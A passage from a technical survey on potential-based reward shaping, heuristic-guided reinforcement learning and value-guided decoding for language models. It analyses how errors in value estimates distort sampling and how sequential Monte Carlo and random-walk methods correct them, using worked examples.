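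As a remedy, Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. This shifts each intermediate reward by a fixed amount, so a designer can match the rewards to a neural network's starting values without changing the network. But the potential at the end must stay zero, so the last step's reward changes by the whole constant. They acknowledge that this may make the agent seek out or avoid every kind of ending early in training.

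Khabibullaev and Dandekar observed a related effect in mazes where stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. Their potentials run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Any step that ends the episode therefore earns a positive bonus, including a step into lava. With a potential based on straight-line distance, a step into lava halfway along the path earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The bonuses over a whole episode add up to the same total whether it ends in lava or at the goal, so avoiding lava remains optimal. But early in training, this potential more than doubled the number of deaths in lava.

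The quality of the estimate also affected how fast agents learned. Agents with a potential based on the shortest walkable path learned the lava maze faster than unshaped agents, but those with the straight-line potential did not. In a maze without lava, some agents with the shortest-path potential and a narrow field of view got stuck in loops and never learned. Since training always stops at some point, such failures change the policy a user gets, even though the optimal policy is the same.

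### Advice about actions

People often find it easier to recommend an action than to rate a state. Later work extended the potential to pairs of states and actions, with the bonus γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The sum telescopes as before, but the shaped Q-values are now Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the amount subtracted depends on the action. If two actions are worth 1 and 0.8 and the adviser gives the better one a potential of 0.5 and the other 0, the shaped values are 0.5 and 0.8. A greedy agent would reject the recommended action, so it has to add Φ(s, a) back before choosing.

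In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice, a way to use arbitrary advice, such as a bonus of 1 for every move to the right. The method learns a potential from the advice during training, so that the resulting shaping bonus comes to match the advice. They argued that the agent only has to add the initial potential Φ₀ back to its shaped Q-values, and that it can act on those Q-values directly if Φ₀ is zero everywhere.

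Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in this argument. The bonuses from time t onwards telescope to −Φ_t, where Φ_t is the potential at time t. The agent therefore has to add back Φ_t, and Φ₀ is right only for the first action. Once the learned potential has settled, the average bonus equals the adviser's raw bonus, so the agent is optimizing the true reward plus the advice, as the bicycle agent did.

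They tested this on a 2-by-2 grid with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. Agents using the original method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration. Adding back Φ_t restored the optimum, but when the adviser recommended moves towards the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents without advice. The potential for a recommended action kept falling during training, so the agent added back less than the amount that had shaped its earlier rewards, which discouraged the recommended action.

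Behboudian and colleagues' own method, policy invariant explicit shaping, doesn't change the reward. The agent learns ordinary Q-values from the true reward and a separate value function from the advice. It chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two and reduces the weight on the advice to zero during training. In their tests, agents found the optimal policy despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice. But the experimenters chose how fast the advice faded separately for each adviser. On the small grid, the bad advice faded over 5 episodes and the good advice over 50. A user who doesn't know how good the advice is can't make this choice in advance. The final policy should still be optimal if the agent keeps exploring for long enough, but fading bad advice slowly wastes training time.

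### Letting the estimate replace the distant future

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use an estimate h of V\* to make the task itself shorter. They choose a number λ between 0 and 1 and train the agent with the reward and discount factor

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − λ) γ E[h(s′)],  γ̃ = λγ.

Setting λ = 1 gives the original task. With λ = 0, the agent looks one step ahead and uses h to estimate the value of everything after that. Values in between mix real rewards with the estimate. If γ is 0.99, the horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. With λ = 0.9, the discount factor falls to λγ = 0.891 and the horizon to about 9 steps, so the agent needs far less experience to solve the task. Potential-based shaping keeps the full horizon, and nothing in the shaped rewards signals to the agent that a shorter one would now be enough.

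The shorter task can have a different solution. Suppose an agent can move between two states without reward, or leave either one for the goal and receive a reward of 1. Both states have a true value of 1 but an estimated value of 2, and γ is 0.99.

- As a potential, the estimate makes each move between the states cost 0.02. Moving back and forth for ever yields −2 in total, while going straight to the goal yields 1 − 2 = −1, so the goal remains the better choice by 1.
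- As a starting value for greedy Q-learning with α = 1, it keeps the agent moving back and forth for about 70 steps. Each move lowers an estimate by 1%, until it falls below 1 and the agent settles on the goal.
- In the shortened task with λ = 0.9, each move between the states pays 0.1 · 0.99 · 2 ≈ 0.2, and moving back and forth for ever is worth 1.82. The goal is worth only 1. The optimal policy for this task never reaches the goal, and its real return is zero.

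More training can't change the last result, because the agent has already solved the task it was given. The goal becomes the better choice again only if λ is above about 0.99.

Cheng and colleagues split the gap between the optimal return and the return of the learned policy into two parts. The regret comes from solving the shortened task imperfectly. The bias comes from solving the shortened task instead of the original one. A smaller λ usually makes the regret easier to reduce but can increase the bias. If h = V\*, the bias is zero for every λ, and adding a constant to h changes nothing. If h is within ε of V\* everywhere, apart from such a constant, the bias is at most

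((1 − λγ)/(1 − γ))² · ε.

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the bound is about 119ε. It is loose, since at λ = 1 it equals ε even though the bias is zero, but it shows how an error can accumulate when the agent encounters it at every step.

A finer bound separates the two directions of error. Underestimates count only in the states that the optimal policy visits. Overestimates count in the states that the learned policy visits, which could be anywhere. To rule out harm from overestimates, Cheng and colleagues require h to be improvable, which means that in every state

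max over a of (r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)]) ≥ h(s).

In words, at least one action must have a one-step lookahead value at least as high as the estimate. The estimate of 2 fails this test, because the best lookahead value is 0.99 · 2 = 1.98. The shortfall is only 0.02, but the agent can lose the whole reward by incurring it repeatedly. An estimate of 0.5 passes, and the agent then goes to the goal for any λ. The true value function of any policy also passes, because the policy's own actions achieve that value on average.

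Improvable estimates can still have nonzero bias. On the four-edge graph with γ = 1, the estimates h(A) = −5 and h(B) = −3 are improvable, but at λ = 0 the agent scores A at −6 and B at −5, so it chooses B, the wrong route. The finer bound allows a loss of 2, and the actual loss is 1. The agent switches to A once λ exceeds 0.5.

A low estimate can be more useful than a closer one if it ranks the states better. Cheng and colleagues show this on a chain of ten cells, where the optimal policy always moves right but a short-sighted one doesn't. The value function of a policy that moves at random is lower at the starting cell than that of the short-sighted policy. With λ = 0.5, the random policy's value function still leads to the optimal policy because, unlike the short-sighted policy's, it rises and falls along the chain much as V\* does.

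In simulated robot tasks, Cheng and colleagues started with λ below 1 and could raise it towards 1 during training. On a reaching task with sparse rewards, their method reached the best performance much faster than the underlying algorithm, which performed poorly with or without potential-based shaping. The gain was small on another task, and on a third the method may have converged to a worse solution. For a hopping robot, the best schedule kept λ nearly constant at 0.95, and values above 0.98 lowered performance. With limited training, a slightly wrong task that could be solved well gave better results than the right task, which could not. The comparison favours the method somewhat, since its two extra settings were tuned for each task.

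### Where optimism and pessimism are safe

Cheng and colleagues recommend estimates that never overestimate a state's value. They note that this is the opposite of the rule in heuristic search, where an admissible heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost and so never underestimates the value. Both rules can be right because the estimates serve different purposes.

Optimism is the safer error when experience will test the estimate. A\* and a Q-learner with optimistic starting values act on a high estimate and then observe what the route or action brings, which corrects the estimate if it was too high. An estimate that is too low can keep the agent away from the experience that would correct it. When λ stays below 1, part of the estimate counts as reward however often the agent visits the state, so an estimate that is too high attracts the agent permanently. Pessimism is safer when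 the estimate replaces future rewards in this way, because an estimate that is too low does harm only if it hides a better path.

The optimism can also come from the learning algorithm. R-max, which builds a model of its environment, treats every action it hasn't tried often enough as if it led to the highest possible return. Earlier work concluded that a potential for R-max must never underestimate the true value. Grześ traces this requirement to a term mistakenly included in the earlier derivation, and proves that it is enough for the potential to be zero at known end states and non-negative at states the algorithm doesn't yet know. Since R-max explores unknown states anyway, the potential only has to guide which of them it tries first.

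Step-by-step guidance without correction resembles the shortened task at λ = 0. At each step, V̂ replaces everything that could follow, and no later experience revises it. Pessimism protects less here than it does for an agent seeking one best action, because underestimating any possible continuation changes the probabilities even when the ranking stays correct.

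## Analysis of step-by-step guidance with a wrong value

Step-by-step guidance uses approximate values in the rule for exact guidance. If these values are wrong but the score of the finished output is right, guidance still samples exactly from some target distribution. The reward that defines that target is the intended reward plus the Bellman errors at the output's prefixes.

### Bellman errors as an added reward

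The algebra is simpler with exponentiated values. Let W(s) = exp(V(s)/β) for the soft value and Ŵ(s) = exp(V̂(s)/β) for its approximation, and let A(s) be the average of Ŵ over the base model's possible next steps from s. Guidance then chooses the next piece a with probability

p(a | s) · Ŵ(s, a) / A(s).

Suppose an output y grows through the prefixes s₀, s₁, …, s_n, where s₀ is empty and s_n is y itself. Multiplying the step probabilities gives

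q(y) = p(y) · Ŵ(s₁)/A(s₀) · Ŵ(s₂)/A(s₁) · … · Ŵ(s_n)/A(s_{n−1}).

Every prefix between the empty one and the finished output appears twice, as Ŵ in one numerator and as A in the next denominator. With an exact final score, Ŵ(s_n) is exp(r(y)/β). Pairing up the other terms gives

q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · [Ŵ(s₁)/A(s₁)] · … · [Ŵ(s_{n−1})/A(s_{n−1})] / A(s₀).

The last divisor is the same for all outputs, so only the terms in square brackets separate q from the target. On the reward scale, each of them becomes

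b(s) = V̂(s) − β log A(s),

which is the Bellman error at s. Guidance therefore samples in proportion to

p(y) · exp([r(y) + b(s₁) + … + b(s_{n−1})]/β).

Guidance acts as if every output that passes through a prefix had extra reward when the prefix's value is higher than its successors' values imply, and less reward when it is lower. In the earlier two-step example, where the estimate for *a* was 0 instead of 0.63, guidance acted as if starting with *a* reduced the reward by 0.63.

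Suppose the possible outputs are the strings aa, ab, ba and bb, each with base probability 1/4 and reward 0, so the target is the base distribution and W is 1 everywhere. If Ŵ(a) = 2 and Ŵ(b) = 1, the guided model chooses a as the first letter with probability 2/3. It then chooses either second letter with equal probability, because the final scores are equal. The four strings therefore get probabilities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The formula gives the same result, since A is 1 after either letter and strings that start with a get an extra factor of 2. With β = 1, this factor is equivalent to adding log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the reward of strings that start with a, although their actual reward is 0.

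The intermediate potentials in reward shaping always cancel, but guidance in effect adds V̂(s) when the model enters state s and subtracts β log A(s) when it leaves. These two terms cancel only if the estimate for s agrees with the estimates one step later.

### Consistent estimates serve some other reward

An estimate is Bellman-consistent if Ŵ(s) = A(s) at every unfinished prefix. All the terms in square brackets then equal 1, and guidance samples exactly in proportion to p(y) · Ŵ(y). This is the intended target if the final scores are exact, and otherwise it is the target for the reward those scores imply.

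In the four-string example, suppose the final scores on the exponentiated scale were 2 for aa and ab and 1 for ba and bb. Then Ŵ(a) = 2 would be consistent, and guidance would again produce probabilities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The preference for a would now be visible in the final scores, whereas with the inconsistent estimate those scores are all correct and the preference comes only from the intermediate values.

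Consistency also limits how far errors in Ŵ can move the output distribution from the target. Suppose Ŵ is within a factor κ of W everywhere, including at finished outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues bound the total variation distance from the target, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outputs. If Ŵ is consistent, this distance is at most √(2 log κ), however long the output. Their bound for other estimates is n times as large for an output of n tokens. With errors of up to 10% (κ = 1.1), the consistent bound is 0.44, while the general bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, once the output reaches three tokens.

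Regression does not guarantee that a network's predicted values are consistent. One way to guarantee consistency is to train a second language model and define the value through the ratio of its token probabilities to those of the base model. Guidance with this implicit value is equivalent to sampling from the second model. According to Rohatgi and colleagues, this may explain an earlier finding that implicit values guide individual tokens better than explicit ones, though implicit values may be harder to learn.

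Some inconsistent estimates are harmless too. Only the relative values of Ŵ among the options at a given step affect guidance, so an error that multiplies Ŵ by the same factor for all of them leaves their probabilities unchanged. If Ŵ(b) were also 2 in the four-string example, both first letters would get the same bonus and each string would again have probability 1/4.

### Rules that block tokens

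Blocking every token that would break a format rule is equivalent to setting Ŵ by hand to 1 for prefixes that can still lead to a valid output and to 0 for all others. The intended target is usually the base distribution restricted to valid outputs, which corresponds to a reward of zero for valid outputs and minus infinity for invalid ones.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the exact rule for this target, which multiplies p(a | s) by h(s, a)/h(s), where h is the probability that the unguided base model would complete a prefix validly. Blocking replaces every positive h with 1. A(s) is then the probability that the base model's next token is allowed, and a valid output gains a factor of 1/A(s) at each intermediate prefix. This factor is largest at prefixes where the base model is most likely to choose a disallowed token. *AdapTrack* (2025) also traces the distortion to the per-step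 totals A(s), which don't cancel because they differ between outputs.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example with strings of three binary digits, a uniform base model and the rule that exactly one digit must be 1. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 should each have probability 1/3, but blocking produces them with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. After an initial 1, only one digit is allowed at each of the two remaining steps, so blocking doubles the base model's probability for 100 twice, but only once for each of the other strings.

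The distortion can be much larger. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), the strings have five binary digits, and a string that starts with 0 may only continue with 0. Sixteen of the 17 valid strings start with 1, and the other is 00000. Blocking allows either first digit, so it produces 00000 half the time instead of once in 17. At four prefixes of 00000, the base model would break the rule with probability 1/2, so blocking multiplies that string's weight by 2⁴ = 16, making it equal to the combined weight of the other 16 valid strings. Every output still obeys the rule, so a test that only checks validity would not detect the problem.

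### How errors grow with length

Rohatgi and colleagues show how a small, consistent error can badly distort the distribution of long outputs. Their base model writes strings of n letters, choosing each letter from a, b and c with equal probability, and the target allows only strings without c. The exact Ŵ for a prefix of length t is (2/3)^(n−t) if it contains no c, and 0 otherwise. The approximate value is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a, and exact otherwise.

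Guidance never writes c, but it writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2. With ε = 0.1 this is 52.4%. In a string of 100 letters, the expected number of a's rises from 50 to 52.4, about half a standard deviation. In a string of 10,000 letters it rises from 5,000 to 5,238, almost five standard deviations. The shift is proportional to n and the standard deviation to √n, so the distance from the target grows as ε√n until it approaches its maximum of 1. It is about 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.98 for 10,000. (These figures include an error in the score for the last letter. An exact final score would make only that one choice fair.)

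Guidance rarely produces strings with no more a's than b's, though they hold about half of the target's probability. At 10,000 letters, it produces a string with equal numbers of each about 85,000 times less often than it should, and strings with fewer a's are even rarer. Drawing a few more samples would therefore not recover this half of the distribution.

An inconsistency of this kind does far more harm than an equally large error in the final scores alone. Suppose only the final scores were 10% too high for strings ending in a, and all earlier values were computed consistently from them. The earlier values would be 5% too high for every prefix without c, so only the choice of the last letter would be biased. The distance from the target would be 0.024 for strings of any length.

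The size of the error in Ŵ also does not reliably predict the harm. Blocking c at each step amounts to giving every prefix without c a value of 1. For the first of 100 letters, this value is too high by a factor of more than 10^17, yet guidance still chooses a and b equally often and samples the target exactly. This error is harmless because it is the same for both letters, whereas the 10% error favours one of them.

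If Ŵ stays within a factor κ of W, the distance can't grow faster than √n. Each step contributes at most (log κ)²/2 to the KL divergence from the target. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence, so the distance is at most (log κ)/2 · √n. For 10% errors and 100 letters, this bound is 0.48. The a/b/c example therefore has the fastest possible growth rate for errors of this kind.

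### A bound from the Bellman error

A small Bellman error at each step doesn't guarantee that Ŵ is close to W, because the errors can build up over many steps. Zhu and Lu use only the Bellman errors to bound the distance from the target. If Ŵ(s) and A(s) are within a factor of 1 + ε of each other at every prefix and the final score is exact, that distance is at most 2tε after t steps.

The proof goes one step at a time. For each prefix length, it compares the base model's distribution over prefixes weighted by Ŵ with the same distribution weighted by A. These are at most 2ε apart because the weights nearly agree. Applying one guided step to the A-weighted distribution gives exactly the Ŵ-weighted distribution over prefixes one step longer. Applying the same step to the prefixes that guidance has actually produced can't increase the existing gap between their distribution and the A-weighted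 one. Each step therefore adds at most 2ε to the gap between the guided and Ŵ-weighted distributions, and after the last step the Ŵ-weighted distribution is the target.

For a text of 1,000 tokens, the bound falls below 1 only when ε is below 0.05%, and it guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 only when ε is at most 0.005%. Few learned value functions are likely to be that accurate at every prefix. But larger errors need not do much harm. In the a/b/c example with 100 letters, the Bellman error is 5% and the actual distance is 0.19, while the bound is 10, which is no constraint. Blocking c produces a Bellman error of 50% at every intermediate prefix without c, but the distance is zero.

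Still, errors can grow in proportion to length, as the bound allows, if they all favour the same early choice. Consider strings of 100 letters made of a and b, with a uniform base model and equal rewards. Ŵ is correctly 1 for all finished strings and for prefixes that start with b. For prefixes that start with a, Ŵ is too high by a factor of 1.01 for each letter still to come. No Bellman error exceeds 1%, but Ŵ(a) is 1.01^99 ≈ 2.68, so 73% of strings start with a instead of 50%. Each later letter is equally likely to be a or b. An evaluator who compared each value only with those one step later would find close agreement everywhere.

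These bounds also require small errors at every prefix, whereas training usually minimizes an average error. Suppose the base model starts a text with an unusual opening once in 1,000 times, and W is 1 everywhere. If Ŵ is 1,000 for this opening and exact for all others, the guided model uses this opening about half the time. Yet the average error of V̂ over texts from the base model is only about 0.007β. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern in *Q♯* about value functions that learn only from the base model's own texts, since guidance may reach prefixes that are rare in that data. Their method alternates between guided generation and training, so the network also trains on the prefixes that guidance reaches.

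### An estimate that comes one step late

Guidance can also fail without favouring any option. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model generates n random binary digits, the reward is the fraction of 1s, and β is 1/n. Under the target, each digit is 1 with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73. The approximate value of a prefix is the exact value of the prefix one digit shorter. This approximation is off by a factor of at most 1.86 and correctly accounts for every digit except the latest.

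At each step, however, guidance chooses only the latest digit. Both options have the same approximate value, so guidance has no effect and the digits remain random. The KL-regularized objective stays at 0.50 when it could be 0.62, regardless of output length. Viewed as an added reward, each Bellman error exactly cancels the latest digit's contribution, up to a constant. An exact final score would restore the reward for the last digit only.

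Such a delay can arise when an output is easier to judge at the end of a sentence or calculation than in the middle. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task with this property, in which the base model writes binary digits in blocks of four. The first three digits are random, and the fourth is a check digit, which is 1 if the first three contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. An output earns a reward only if all its check digits are 0. The third digit in each block therefore determines whether the block succeeds. Judging the block is easy once the check digit is written, but predicting the result before then requires computing a parity, which is hard for neural networks to learn.

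A network that has learned only the easy part gives both options for the third digit the same value. Guidance then gets each block right with probability 1/2, so it gets eight blocks in a row right once in 256 attempts. When Rohatgi and colleagues trained networks on a version with blocks of five, the networks learned to read the check digits well before they learned to predict them. A method that can go back and change earlier choices can still use the late information, but step-by-step guidance never goes back.

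### The average value as a substitute for the soft value

A network can be perfectly accurate and still guide a model to the wrong distribution if it predicts the wrong quantity. The average value of a prefix is

M(s) = E[r(y) | s],

the mean reward over the base model's completions. Its gap from the soft value follows from a short expansion. When rewards vary little compared with β, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β + r²/(2β²). Averaging this, using log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2 and dropping higher powers gives

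V(s) ≈ M(s) + Var(r | s)/(2β).

The average value is never higher than the soft value, and the gap grows as the completions vary more in quality. If all the options at a step have equally variable completions, the gap is roughly the same for each and has little effect on which one is chosen. If some options have more variable completions than others, average-value guidance chooses those options too rarely.

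The added-reward formula applies because M is the exact reward for a finished output, and it shows where the difference arises. The average value of a prefix equals the mean of the average values one step later, but exponentiating before averaging gives a higher number whenever those values differ. Every Bellman error is therefore zero or negative, and is roughly −1/(2β) times the variance of M over the possible next steps. Average-value guidance in effect penalizes an output for passing through prefixes where M varies widely across the possible next steps.

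Zhou and colleagues use a small tree to show that guiding with average values can reverse a choice. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the base model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. The average values are 0.1 on the left and 0.05 on the right, so average-value guidance favours the left. As β approaches zero, it always goes left and gets 0.1, while exact guidance always goes right, picks the ending with the reward and gets 1.

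The table gives figures for a base model that takes each branch half the time. The left branch has a soft value of 0.1 throughout.

| β | Soft value of right branch | Mean + variance/(2β) | Exact guidance goes right | Average-value guidance goes right | Expected reward, exact | Expected reward, average-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 49.6% | 48.8% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 99.8% | 37.8% | 1.00 | 0.44 |
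| 0.01 | 0.97 | 2.43 | nearly 100% | 0.7% | 1.00 | 0.11 |

At β = 1, the two methods almost agree. At β = 0.1, average-value guidance reaches an objective of 0.32, about half the best possible value of 0.63 but still well above the base model's 0.075. If a user then lowers β to increase the reward, the reward falls, because guidance follows the misleading averages more closely. The expansion also fails at such a low β, because it puts the soft value above the highest possible reward.

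Zhou and colleagues add that average-value guidance can also end up further from the base model than exact guidance does. If the base model goes left with probability p_L and right with probability p_R, always going left has a KL divergence of log(1/p_L). They give log(1/p_R) for exact guidance, but this leaves out the choice of the good ending, which adds log 20 ≈ 3. Their conclusion therefore holds when p_L is less than a twentieth of p_R, and average-value guidance then gets both a lower reward and a larger divergence.

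The reversal in the tree depends on the partial reward of 0.1. If every output is simply right or wrong, with a reward of 1 or 0, the average value is the probability of success, P, and the exact exponentiated value is

W = 1 + P · (exp(1/β) − 1).

Both values rise with P, the chance of success, so they rank the options in the same order, but average-value guidance favours the better option too weakly when success is rare and too strongly when it is likely. At β = 0.1, doubling the chance of success from 1% to 2% doubles the option's weight under exact guidance but raises it by only 11% under average-value guidance. Doubling the chance from 50% to 100% also doubles the weight under exact guidance but multiplies it by 148 under average-value guidance.

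Here, the remedy needs no new training, since W can be computed from the output of a network that predicts P. For other rewards, Zhou and colleagues train a network to predict the whole distribution of rewards over the base model's completions, which is enough to compute the soft value for any β.

### The objective of controlled decoding

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* presents average-value guidance as the exact solution to a different problem. For each prefix, it defines an objective for the next token alone,

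λ · (expected rise in average value) − (KL divergence of the next-token distribution from the base model's),

where λ corresponds to 1/β. The paper proves that exactly one rule maximizes this objective, and that the rule chooses each token in proportion to p(a | s) · exp(λM(s, a)). By this standard, average-value guidance makes no error.

The average value in this objective is calculated as if the base model wrote everything after the next token without guidance. If guidance acted only at the fork in the tree, going left would be better, since the base model would then average 0.1 on the left and only 0.05 on the right. But guidance also acts on the right branch, where at β = 0.1 the guided model picks the good ending more than 99.9% of the time, and the value used at the fork doesn't account for this.

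The paper acknowledges that its token-by-token formulation is more restrictive than an objective for the whole text. It still compares methods by the expected reward and KL divergence of whole texts, and notes that this favours competing methods that optimize those quantities directly. Experiments on language models show that the paper's rule can do well in such comparisons, but the proof that the rule is optimal doesn't cover these whole-text measures.

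## Theorems on methods that correct the guidance

Step-by-step guidance multiplies an output's probability by an unwanted factor Ŵ(s)/A(s) at each intermediate prefix. Sequential Monte Carlo corrects for these factors by comparing many partial outputs, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm by comparing complete drafts, and a random walk from Rohatgi and colleagues by sometimes deleting text already generated. If finished outputs have exact scores, all three methods converge to the target distribution with almost any intermediate values. The intermediate values still determine whether this takes a few drafts or an infeasible amount of computation.

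### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo grows N partial outputs, called particles, side by side. In the simplest version, which Zhu and Lu analyse, all particles start empty and the program repeats three operations until they are complete:

1. The base model adds one piece to each particle, without guidance.
2. The program gives each particle the weight Ŵ(new prefix)/Ŵ(old prefix), where Ŵ is 1 for the empty prefix.
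3. The program draws N particles from the current ones in proportion to their weights. It may draw the same particle several times, so particles with high weights multiply and those with low weights tend to disappear.

At the end, the program returns one particle at random.

To see why this works, suppose that the program skipped the third operation and multiplied the weights along each output instead. The product would be

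Ŵ(s₁)/1 · Ŵ(s₂)/Ŵ(s₁) · … · Ŵ(s_n)/Ŵ(s_{n−1}) = Ŵ(s_n) = exp(r(y)/β).

In the product of a particle's weights, every intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels, as potentials do in reward shaping. The base model generates y with probability p(y), so the weighted share of y is proportional to p(y) · exp(r(y)/β), which is the target. Resampling replaces the weights with copies, giving each particle a number of copies proportional to its weight on average, so with enough particles the proportions stay the same.

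In the four-string example, aa, ab, ba and bb should be equally likely, but Ŵ(a) is 2 and Ŵ(b) is 1, so guidance chooses a as the first letter two-thirds of the time. In sequential Monte Carlo, half the particles start with a and half with b. Their weights are 2 and 1, so after resampling, two-thirds start with a. The base model then adds the second letter, giving the strings shares of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The final weights are 1/2 for aa and ab, because Ŵ falls from 2 to 1, and 1 for ba and bb. Multiplying the shares by these weights gives 1/6 for every string, as the target requires.

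These shares are exact only in the limit of many particles. With two particles, the program returns a string starting with "a" 54.6% of the time. The figure is 51.7% with ten particles and 50.2% with 100. For larger numbers of particles N, the excess over 50% is roughly 0.19/N.

For the factors to cancel, Ŵ must be positive for every prefix that can lead to an output in the target, because no later weight can bring back a particle that has disappeared. The program must also divide by the same number it multiplied by one step earlier. If Ŵ is a plug-in estimate from a few random completions, the program has to store it, because a fresh estimate would generally differ and the two would not cancel.

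Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, found a more serious error of this kind in an algorithm from the tutorial by Uehara and colleagues. The algorithm's weights include Ŵ(new prefix) but are not divided by Ŵ(old prefix), so the result is biased even with infinitely many particles. In the four-string example, all final weights would be 1, and strings starting with a would remain twice as common as the others.

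### Hand-written values and better proposals

Intermediate values can be very crude because they cancel. In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) write them by hand to make small language models use a particular construction, such as *enjoy* followed by an -ing verb, in conversation with a learner. During generation, a text search reduces a penalty once *enjoy* appears. This search is imprecise, because it also matches phrases like *enjoy something*. When the text is complete, a parser checks for the whole construction, and this check alone defines the target.

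However, the convergence theorem does not quite describe their system, which returns the particle with the highest weight instead of a random one. In the four-string example with many particles, that rule would almost always return a string starting with b, because those strings have the higher final weight.

With a limited number of particles, the results depend on the quality of the values. If Ŵ is 1 for every unfinished prefix, all weights are equal until the end, and the method amounts to drawing N complete outputs and choosing among them. If the base model produces a good output once in 1,000 attempts, only about 10% of runs with 100 particles will include one. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in diffusion models. When paths to a high reward are rare, most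 particles move into low-reward regions before the program reweights them.

A program can avoid some of this waste by choosing the next piece with something better than the base model. If it chooses piece a with probability q(a | s), it must also multiply the weight by p(a | s)/q(a | s). *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to correct diffusion models already fine-tuned for the reward.

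If step-by-step guidance chooses the pieces, the weight becomes A(s)/Ŵ(s), the inverse of the factor that guidance introduced. In the four-string example, this weight is again 1/2 after a and 1 after b. If the values are exact, every weight is 1, so even a single particle samples from the target.

Computing A(s) requires the value of every possible next piece, which is often impractical. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues therefore draw several candidates for each particle, choose one with probability proportional to its weight, and give the particle the candidates' average weight. This takes more computation per particle but makes the weights less noisy.

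### How many particles are enough

For the version without guidance, Zhu and Lu prove how many particles are sufficient. Suppose Ŵ never rises or falls by more than a factor of L in one step, and Ŵ(s) and A(s) are always within a factor of 1 + ε of each other. For outputs of T steps, the total variation distance from the target is at most δ if

N ≥ L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ).

The proof adds up the bias from T rounds of resampling. Resampling causes bias when particles differ in their expected total weight from that point on. The current step can make two particles differ by a factor of up to L², and each later step can multiply this ratio by up to (1 + ε)². If q is the largest possible ratio, one round adds at most q³/(2N) to the distance.

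With T = 100 steps, the factor (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) is about 370 for ε = 0.01 and about 4 × 10²⁴ for ε = 0.1. For ε = 0.01, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, the full formula gives 12 million particles. If ε is at most 1/T, the factor stays below e⁶ ≈ 403 for any number of steps, and the total computation grows only as L⁶T²/δ.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and a program may need far fewer particles. For the four strings, L is 2, ε is 1 and T is 2, so the theorem guarantees a distance of at most 4,096/N. The actual distance is about 0.19/N.

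Zhu and Lu show, though, that some exponential growth is unavoidable for any sampler that can only draw next pieces from the base model and look up the values of prefixes. Such a sampler needs time proportional to at least (1 + ε)^(2T/3) to get within a distance of 1/3 of the target on every problem that fits their assumptions. For ε = 0.1, this factor is about 570 for 100 steps and 4 × 10²⁷ for 1,000 steps.

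The proof uses a base model that writes 30 random binary digits, the first 20 of which may match a secret password. Ŵ is 1 for all prefixes of up to 20 digits. After that, it doubles with each digit if the first 20 match the password and halves if they don't. A finished output with the password has 2²⁰ times the weight of one without it, which makes up for its rarity, so outputs with the password hold just over half of the target's probability. But Ŵ gives no information about the password until all 20 digits are in place, so the sampler has to try a substantial share of about a million possibilities. This happens even though Ŵ(s) and A(s) never differ by more than a factor of 2.

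For errors below 100%, the published proof is slightly imprecise, because it sets the number of options per step to 1 + ε, which is then not a whole number. The argument still works if the base model has only one option at most steps. For ε = 0.1, one binary choice about every seven steps gives the same bound.

### A random walk that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues correct a single output by letting it shrink as well as grow. At each step, their algorithm does nothing with probability 1/2. Otherwise it deletes the latest piece of the current prefix s or adds a new piece a, with probabilities in proportion to

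- Ŵ(s) for deleting the latest piece, and
- p(a | s) · Ŵ(s, a) for adding a.

An empty prefix can only grow, and a finished output can only shrink.

We can treat each prefix as linked to the one that is one piece shorter by a connection of strength p(s) · Ŵ(s), where s is the longer prefix and p(s) is the base model's probability of writing it. The rule then chooses among the connections at the current prefix in proportion to their strength. In the long run, such a walk visits each prefix or finished output in proportion to the total strength of its connections. A finished output has only one connection, with strength p(y) · exp(r(y)/β), so finished outputs appear in exactly the target proportions. Wrong intermediate values only change how often the walk visits unfinished prefixes.

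In the four-string example, the walk moves from the empty prefix to a twice as often as to b, but when it doesn't pause, it deletes the letter with probability 2/3 at a and only 1/2 at b. In the long run, it spends 30% of its time at a and 20% at b, but 5% at each of the four finished strings.

The walk generalizes one that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for drawing random solutions to combinatorial problems. In their setting, the value of a partial solution depends on the number of ways to complete it. They showed that rough counts are enough for accurate sampling.

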